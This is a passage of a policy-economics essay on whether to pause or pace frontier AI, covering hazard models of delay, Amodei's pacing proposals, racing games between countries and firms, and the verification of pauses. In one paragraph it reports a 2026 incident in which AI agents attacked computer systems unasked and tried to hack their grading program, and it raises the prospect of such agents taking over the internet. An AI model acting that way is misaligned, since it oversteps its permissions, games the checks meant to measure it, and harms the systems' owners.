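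These numbers depend on judgments. The 75% risk, the 18-month takeoff and the productivity of safety research all come from the AI Futures Project's worked example. The group judged that strict outside assessment of risk would lower the danger from 75% to 40%. Gan interprets that drop as the effect of a 12-month pause and calculates from it that each month of ordinary safety research removes 8.3% of all later hazard, a figure that no experiment supports.

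Some results are sensitive to the assumptions. If the takeoff would take 36 months at full speed, the most protective version gives up 43% of five-year services instead of 13%. If half of what researchers learn from early models stops applying to later ones, the policy can keep both promises only if safety research is more productive than the scenario assumes. The ceiling is also loose. It allows a combined hazard of 4.9% a month across three companies, and staying at that level for 30 months would mean a 77% chance of catastrophe. The risk under the policy is much lower because the hazard stays far below the ceiling most of the time.

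The case for some delay holds even at a much lower starting risk. If the risk at full speed were 5% and every hazard in the scenario shrank in proportion, the same policy would reduce it to about 0.3%. That 4.7-point cut is over eight times the 0.56 points a one-year delay needs to break even when AI would halve the death rate. Safety research would have to remove only about 1% of the remaining risk each month to reach that threshold over the year. A reader who thinks the AI Futures Project greatly overestimates both the danger and what safety research can achieve could still favor waiting a year.

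### When a pause makes things worse

A pause has a cost in safety as well as in money, because the most advanced existing model stays in use and may cause a catastrophe in the meantime. If the laboratory afterwards resumes exactly as before, Gan shows that a short pause lowers the total hazard by

m × A − w

for each month it lasts. Here m is the fraction of later hazard that a month of research removes, A is the total hazard still ahead, and w is the monthly hazard from keeping the current model. At the start of the takeoff this is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or about 0.117. The present model is fairly safe at that stage and nearly all the danger lies ahead, so a month of learning is very valuable.

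Late in the takeoff, w is large and A is small. If ordinary safety research continues during the pause, a pause that starts after about month 16 of the 18 raises the total risk. If the laboratory gives all its computing power to customers while it pauses, it learns at half the usual speed, and that point comes about a month earlier. A government that waits for unmistakable evidence of danger might therefore pause AI so late that it raises the risk, by leaving the world exposed for longer to a system that nobody knows how to control.

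It is sometimes better to start a pause later. Researchers may learn more from stronger models, and what they learn from weak ones may become outdated. If safety research becomes three times as productive during the takeoff and half of the early knowledge is lost, the best 12-month pause starts in month nine and leaves a risk of 27%. Starting at once would leave 30%, so pausing too early adds only three percentage points of risk in this case.

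Slowing down is most clearly dangerous if safety research achieves nothing. Limiting the share of computing power spent on capability research then makes the laboratory spend longer at every level, including the most dangerous ones. In the scenario, a limit that uses up the allowed year of delay raises the risk by 5.4 percentage points. Requiring the laboratory to do its research with older models raises it by 16.8 points, because most of that delay comes near the end.

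An early 12-month pause still lowers the risk by 4.7 points under the same assumption, even though nobody learns anything. The risk falls because computing power builds up during the pause, so the laboratory then passes through the dangerous levels faster. This works only if the hazard of advancing rises in proportion to speed. If it rises faster than that, the sudden catch-up could cancel the benefit or make the pause harmful. This is the worry about a "compute overhang", and it is a reason to limit the speed of development after a pause as well as during it.

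### Amodei's case for pacing

Amodei's argument for pacing depends on safety research being productive now. He thinks earlier proposals to slow down, which go back to 2023, made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can act on their own, deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can examine the problem directly. He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk, though he doesn't estimate by how much.

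Two developments in 2026 convinced Amodei. AI has been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it increasingly helps build its own successors. And in an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems without being asked to and tried to hack the program grading them. The damage was minimal, but Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet. He puts the possible cost at hundreds of billions of dollars, far short of extinction, but he expects the damage to grow with the models' abilities.

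His September plan has three steps. First, AI companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Companies in democratic countries then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments because some forms of coordination between competitors raise legal problems. Finally, democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

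Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlines legislation to put this into practice. The legislation would require risk assessments and audits as well as evaluators, control the pace of frontier development, and set speed limits to prevent AI from taking over the whole process of improving itself. He rejects stopping or pausing as infeasible and undesirable, since authoritarian states might then build AI first and people would lose its benefits. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely.

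In the follow-up, Amodei also objects to the way economists usually frame the problem. Amodei says it is wrong to think of AI as a throw of the dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on how carefully people build it. This is a fair criticism of using a single break-even risk. If care can lower the danger, an AI program that passes the break-even test can still be much worse than a slower version of it. The test is still useful, because some risk will remain however careful people are, and a government has to decide whether that risk is acceptable.

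Sam Altman of OpenAI backed the September proposal. According to Amodei, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed the same month, recommends steps similar to using embedded evaluators. But people can support evaluators without supporting a slower pace, and President Trump still describes AI as a race to win. South Korea's science minister objects that a country behind the leaders can't risk slowing down. This objection conflicts with Amodei's plan less than it seems to, because he is mainly addressing the leading companies.

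Amodei's own forecasts raise a more awkward objection. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and mentions that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. If he is right, many people will die for each year that AI is delayed. He claims that pacing needn't sacrifice commercial advantage or America's lead, but that claim doesn't account for these deaths. On the figures in the first table, pacing would have to lower the risk of extinction by at least half a percentage point a year to make up for them. The phrase "greatly reduce" suggests he expects a larger reduction than that, but he should give an estimate.

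A pause would also be difficult to enforce. A regulator can measure how much computing power a company uses, but has more trouble telling safety research from capability research, and some work is both. A company could slow its official training program and spend the time on improvements that make the next model stronger, in which case the pause would add exposure to risk without much protection.

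Amodei has a commercial interest in how governments respond. Anthropic sells frontier models, and limits on every company would hurt its business less than slowing down alone. They could also make it harder for competitors to overtake it. He acknowledges that people have accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, or shaping rules to suit itself, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field even when a company means to set a good example. His commercial interest is a reason to give weight to commitments that are expensive to keep, but it doesn't make his argument wrong, and a slower pace could also reduce Anthropic's sales. The commitment he made alone in September, to let evaluators in, doesn't slow anything by itself. But if evaluators can report how much safer models become in an extra month, they will be measuring what the whole case for delay depends on.

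## Allowing for what other countries will do

The estimates of the losses and gains from delay assumed that one decision-maker controls AI. In practice, several countries and companies decide separately, and critics of slowing down usually reply that somebody else will build the technology anyway. If that is true, a country that holds back gives up the growth but removes only the danger that its own work would have added.

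### The risk that one country can change

In the case where γ is 2, welfare is 325 without AI and 341.7 with it, and the break-even risk is 4.9%. Suppose a rival will build AI whatever happens, at a 20% risk of extinction, and a second program would raise the total risk to 22%. A country that abstains has an expected welfare of 0.80 × 325 = 260, while one that builds gets 0.78 × 341.7 = 266.5. Nobody deciding for the whole world should accept a 22% risk for this gain, yet the country does better by building. It should divide the 2 percentage points of risk it adds by the 80% chance of survival that remains, and compare the result, 2.5%, with the 4.9% limit.

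*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might reason this way and accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI because falling behind a rival seems worse. The arithmetic is correct, but it treats the rival's decision as fixed. If the rival is building only because it expects this country to build, and this country reasons the same way, the two create a danger that neither wanted.

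Two invented examples show how this can happen. In both, two similar countries each decide once whether to build AI, and a country that abstains gains nothing from the other's AI. In the first example, the risk of extinction is 4% if one country builds and 8% if both do. In the second, it is 8% if one builds and 10% if both do. The table gives one country's expected welfare.

| Risk with one builder, with two | Neither builds | Only this country builds | Only the rival builds | Both build |
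|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4%, 8% | 325 | 328.0 | 312.0 | 314.3 |
| 8%, 10% | 325 | 314.3 | 299.0 | 307.5 |

With risks of 4% and 8%, each country does better by building, whatever its rival does. If the rival abstains, a country gets 328.0 by building and 325 by abstaining. If the rival builds, it gets 314.3 by building and 312.0 by abstaining. Both countries therefore build and end up with 314.3 each, although each would have had 325 if neither had built. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*.

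If the risk is 8% when one country builds and 10% when both do, building alone is a loss, because 8% is above the 4.9% limit. A country that expects its rival to abstain should therefore abstain too. But if the rival builds, most of the risk is already present, and joining in raises welfare from 299.0 to 307.5. This is an *assurance game*, in which each side holds back if it trusts the other to do the same. On these figures, a country should abstain if it thinks its rival is more than 44% likely to abstain.

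At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis was asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He answered, "I think so." Amodei said he would prefer that too, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach (Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin*, 2026). Their willingness to stop together fits either game, since both sides prefer mutual restraint in each. Amodei's worry about enforcement matters more in the prisoner's dilemma, where each side would still gain by breaking its word.

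### Why trust is enough in one case and not in the other

In the assurance game, the countries need good information about each other's plans. Open records, inspections or a public commitment that is hard to reverse could raise each side's confidence above 44%, at which point neither has a reason to cheat.

In the prisoner's dilemma, a country that is completely sure of its rival's restraint has the most to gain from building. Sanctions could remove that incentive, but they would have to cut the lone builder's consumption by about 27% permanently to bring its welfare down from 328.0 to 325. The rival's own response is a more practical deterrent. If the rival finds out in time and starts building too, the first country's welfare is 314.3 instead of 328.0, so a 22% chance of that response is enough to remove the expected gain from cheating. The threat is also credible, because a country that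 sees its rival building does better by building too.

Both examples assume that a country without its own AI gets none of the benefits, but the three-country comparison of builders and users cast doubt on that. In the prisoner's dilemma, an abstaining country would no longer follow its rival into building if it could get more than 15% of the welfare gain by using the rival's AI. In the assurance game, the threshold is 55%. Sharing access can therefore weaken a race, but it can also leave each country hoping that another will take the risk. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that companies can have both problems. They may deploy AI too early because being first is an advantage, or wait too long in order to learn from rivals' experience.

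Countries have more reason to race if they believe the winner takes everything. "You're going to have a winner and a loser," Trump said when he signed the White House accord in September, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*. If being the only builder brought a military or political prize worth more than about 12 units of welfare, the assurance game would become a prisoner's dilemma. When γ is 2, no economic prize could be that large, because even infinite consumption would add only about 8 units to welfare with AI. Someone who thinks countries will race at a high risk of extinction is therefore assuming that they value power or fear a rival that has it.

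An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that AI competition will not have a single winner because it has no finish line, rivals rapidly copy the leader's discoveries, and racing ahead often speeds rivals up. These are good reasons to expect less benefit from leading, though a temporary lead could still matter in a war.

A country may also build AI because it believes its own would be safer than a rival's. Building first could lower the total risk if it stopped a more careless rival, but both sides can believe they are the safer one. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which models a race between two players such as the United States and China, calls a version of this problem the "Saviour's Trap". The trap can arise even when one side does spend more on safety than the other.

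### Costs that fall on other countries

A government that considers only its own citizens still has a reason to avoid extinction, since they would die too, but it ignores the harm to everyone else. When one country builds at a 4% risk, its own welfare rises by 3 units per person and the other country's falls by 13, so the builder could not compensate the other country out of its gain. If two countries build and bring the risk to 8%, welfare in a third country that builds nothing falls from 325 to 299, and no decision by that country would change this.

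If the other country's citizens count equally, the limit for a single builder halves to 2.5%, as in the earlier case where half the population gained nothing from AI. The United States has about 4% of the world's people. If it kept all the gains, and everyone in the world counted equally and started with an average American's welfare, its limit would be about 0.2%. If the whole world shared the gains, the limit would return to 4.9%.

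The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to a less cautious competitor, and that governments face a similar choice if they think other countries are not taking comparable precautions.

### What the racing models add

The formal study of AI races began with *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In its model, each team has some level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its safety level is the chance that the world avoids disaster. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a safe victory by another team at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, so e measures the enmity between teams.

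If the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader's best safety level is its lead divided by enmity (e), up to 1. If the leader chose more safety than this, the second team would have an incentive to cut its own precautions and win. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, which means a team thinks losing is as bad as disaster, safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. The chance falls to 50% if enmity is 0.4, and the leader can be fully safe if enmity is 0.2. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) builds on this model to study a promise by developers to share very large profits, which makes losing less bad.

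Anthropic uses similar reasoning about the United States and China. It wants chip controls and better protection against copying to secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months, and warns that in a close race companies would release models without prudent testing and governments would hesitate to regulate. It also points to weaker safety practices in China, where only 3 of 13 top laboratories had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. The model by Armstrong and colleagues supports the view that a developer with a lead gives up less by being cautious. But the leader in that model uses its whole lead for safety, whereas a real company or government could use it to get further ahead.

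In most models, more competitors make the race more dangerous. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same total is split among more firms, more of it goes to speed and the risk rises. Beyond a critical number, firms keep racing even though reaching artificial general intelligence has a negative expected value for them. The reason, Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, is that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

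According to the paper, giving each firm more resources always brings AI sooner. This raises the risk when there are many firms but can lower it when there are few, because they also spend more on safety. Limits on computing power could therefore make a small group of developers less safe. If a firm can credibly commit to going slowly, its rivals slow down too. Bueno de Mesquita suggests that this is one reason companies may ask for regulation, even if they aren't public-spirited, because common rules relieve the pressure on all of them.

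These models have firms choose once. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let two firms change speed at any time and respond to each other. Safety improves at a steady fraction g of the maximum speed of development. While the most capable AI is ahead of safety, the firms face a hazard that would end both firms' profits. Full-speed development raises a firm's own profits at a rate α and lowers its rival's at a rate β. If the hazard is constant, the result depends on two cutoffs:

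- Below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race, and no equilibrium based on their current positions keeps them at a safe pace for good.
- Between that figure and (1 − g)α, both racing and pacing are stable.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is stable and racing is not.

Suppose that α is 10% a year, β is 6% and safety advances at half the maximum speed. Racing together then adds 2% a year to each firm's profits compared with pacing together, so a hazard below 2% does not make them slow down. Against a rival that races regardless, racing adds 5% a year to a firm's profits, so it slows down only if the hazard is higher than that. The firms in the model care about disaster only because it ends their profits. These profit figures are invented, but the gap between private and public interests is large, since under Jones's assumptions with γ = 2, people should accept a recurring hazard of only about 0.1% a year.

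In the middle range, each firm can keep to the safe pace as long as the other does, and race forever if the other starts racing. The threat deters racing whenever the firms would rather both pace than both race, so if they can watch and respond to each other, a prisoner's dilemma can become something closer to an assurance game. The threat is less effective if firms can hide what they have built. With the same 3% hazard and 10% discount rate, pacing holds only if hidden progress is discovered within about 4.8 years. If profits, hazard and discounting all ran ten times as fast, the limit would be about six months.

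This seems to contradict *Racing to the precipice*, which found that the danger rises as teams learn more about one another's capabilities. But teams in that paper's model choose only once, so a team that learns a rival is close behind has a reason to cut safety and no chance to agree on a slower pace. Regular disclosure between rivals who can respond is much better than a single revelation just before the finish.

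Trust matters even when rivals can see each other. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh assume that a decision to stop is permanent and that each firm thinks its rival might be a fanatic who will never stop. They find that every equilibrium ends in disaster when trust is low, that either outcome is possible when trust is moderate, and that two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever when trust is high. Faster detection can backfire when trust is moderate, because each firm may wait to see the other stop first.

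### How long a leader can pause alone

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) adds a rival country to the 18-month takeoff scenario that carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. The rival is six months behind, but it needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that halts, because most of its progress comes from copying and there is less to copy as the gap closes. In a simplified version, the gap is 100 units, and the rival initially gains 13 units a month by copying and 3.4 by its own research. At that rate it would close the gap in six months, but once the leader stops, copying yields less every month and catching up takes twice as long.

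A leader can therefore pause for up to a year without losing its lead. In Gan's scenario, this pause cuts the worldwide risk from 80% in a full-speed race to 29%, close to the 27% that remains if both countries pause for 12 months. This is the best available answer to the claim that restraint by one country achieves nothing. But it applies only to a country with a lead, and it assumes that the follower's program stops being dangerous once the leader finishes, perhaps because the leader's AI provides a defense. If the follower carries on and remains dangerous, the risk is 99% in a race and 94% if the leader pauses.

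Some domestic rules do harm when a rival is racing. A ceiling on the leader's monthly risk lowers the danger its own AI poses from 75% to 65%, but raises the worldwide danger from 80% to 97%. Requiring the leader's researchers to use older models raises the worldwide danger to 87%. Both rules slow the leader mostly near the end of the race, when the rival can catch up and two highly dangerous programs run at the same time.

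### Why a verified pause runs out of time

If both countries pause for longer than a year, the risk keeps falling, to 7% with a 24-month pause and 2.3% with a 36-month pause. These figures assume that the first country to finish ends the danger from the other. If it doesn't, a 24-month pause still leaves a 79% risk. But computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a country that cheats in month 24 has far more chips than it would have had at the start. It therefore catches up faster and leaves its rival less time to respond.

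Gan's agreement is a prisoner's dilemma with inspections. Each country gets 2.5 if both pause, 3.2 if it cheats and gets away with it, 1.0 if both race, and 0.6 if it keeps waiting while the other advances. Inspectors discover cheating at a rate of m findings a month, and the other country then restarts. For a country to prefer honesty, the chance of discovery within the response time w must be at least 32%, which requires

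m ≥ 0.383 / w.

Inspections cost each country 27 × m, where m is the number of findings a month. Each country gains 1.5 from cooperating, so neither will pay for more than 1.5/27, or about 0.056, findings a month. Both conditions can hold only if the response time is at least 6.9 months.

| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time, in months | Findings a month needed to deter cheating | Payoff after paying for inspections |
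|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

Racing has a value of 1.0, so the agreement holds through month 18.9. After that, the burden of the inspections needed to deter cheating exceeds the agreement's value. If both countries also do equal amounts of verified safety research, cooperation becomes safer and more valuable, and the agreement holds through month 25.5.

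The 32% chance of discovery is enough to deter a government that weighs the odds as Gan assumes, but a government that cheated anyway would have a 68% chance of going undetected. A country that also wanted protection from governments that aren't deterred would need much more inspection.

The dates also depend heavily on assumptions. The takeoff scenario, the six-month gap and the 12-month catch-up time are judgments from the AI Futures Project, and the amount of copying comes from fitting the model to that gap and catch-up time. Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of inspections for illustration, and says that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control. He also fixes the leader's chance to cheat at 12 months. The model does derive the fall in catch-up time as computing power grows. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

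| Assumption | When the agreement holds |
|---|---|
| Main example | Through month 18.9 |
| Both countries do matched safety research | Through month 25.5 |
| Inspections cost half as much | Through month 31.8 |
| Inspections cost twice as much | Never |
| Restarting takes two months | Through month 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months instead of six | Through month 10.9 |
| Follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never |
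| Leader would win 55% of control in a race instead of half | Through month 10.8 |
| Payoffs use the scenario's own risks | From month 6.1 to month 10.4 |

The last row raises the most doubt about the main result. In Gan's game, a race has a 40% chance of catastrophe, but in the scenario the chance is 80%. At that risk, a leader that caught its rival cheating would rather keep waiting than restart, so its threat to restart isn't credible until about six months of safety research have made a race less dangerous. The general lesson that a pause needs faster detection as it goes on is much more reliable than month 18.9 or any other date.

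The table also complicates the argument for widening America's lead. If the follower copied half as fast, it would need nearly 15 months to catch up, which would help both a pause by the leader and an agreement. But a follower that expects to lose the race has less to gain from the agreement and more reason to cheat. Chip controls could therefore provide more time but make the other side harder to satisfy.

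The AI Futures Project has proposed that the United States and China pause from 2035 to 2040. That is far longer than any pause in the table, so it would need cheaper inspections, a larger gain from cooperating, or detection standards that tighten every year.

### Treaties that worked and the commitments of 2026

Rival countries have restrained themselves before. Gan cites the US-Soviet nuclear arms agreements, the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and the Paris Agreement on climate change. An AI agreement would need all three of the tasks that an American assessment of how to verify the START arms treaty identified: collecting information, judging whether a violation matters, and having countermeasures ready in time.

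The Montreal Protocol dealt with the incentives more directly. It restricted trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with countries outside the treaty, and richer members later paid poorer ones to comply. These measures made staying out less attractive, as solving a prisoner's dilemma requires. Substitutes also made the chemicals fairly cheap to give up, while giving up advanced AI could be very expensive. The Paris Agreement brought in nearly every country, but each sets its own target and faces no penalty for missing it. An AI pause has one advantage over both treaties, because two countries could achieve most of it themselves.

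The commitments governments and companies made in 2026 are much weaker. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and leaders of six American companies signed on September 29, calls for frontier developers to have internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and oversight by a board committee. It creates no new regulatory requirements, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026) notes that the accord has no penalties and doesn't specify who will choose the auditors or what standards they will apply. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that the companies have since agreed to hire auditors by the end of December, and that minimum standards for internal controls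 are due a month later.

Auditors could make it easier for American companies to trust one another, which would help in an assurance game. But the accord has them check whether each company's controls work, and sets no limit on how fast any company may advance. It also gives the United States no information about China, and gives China no assurance about the United States.

The United States and China, the two countries that matter most to an AI race, did not sign the November 9 Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Neither did Google or Meta. Six countries signed, including France and Canada, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The signers promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to have outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety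 group says it lacks teeth* (2026).

Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). The Red Lines campaign had wanted governments to agree on enforceable limits by the end of 2026. A UN appeal can involve countries that bear the risk without building AI themselves, but it can't make either leading power accept inspections.

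The most relevant step between those two powers may be a smaller one, a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Amodei welcomes White House moves to set one up with China, though he still wants to keep export controls. A hotline could stop an accident from looking like an attack, and regular use might build some trust. It would not reveal a secret training program, because a cheating country would have no reason to call. Detecting one would take inspections of chips and data centers, and the tools for this still need work. Fudenberg and Koh report that more than 1,300 computer scientists have signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing.
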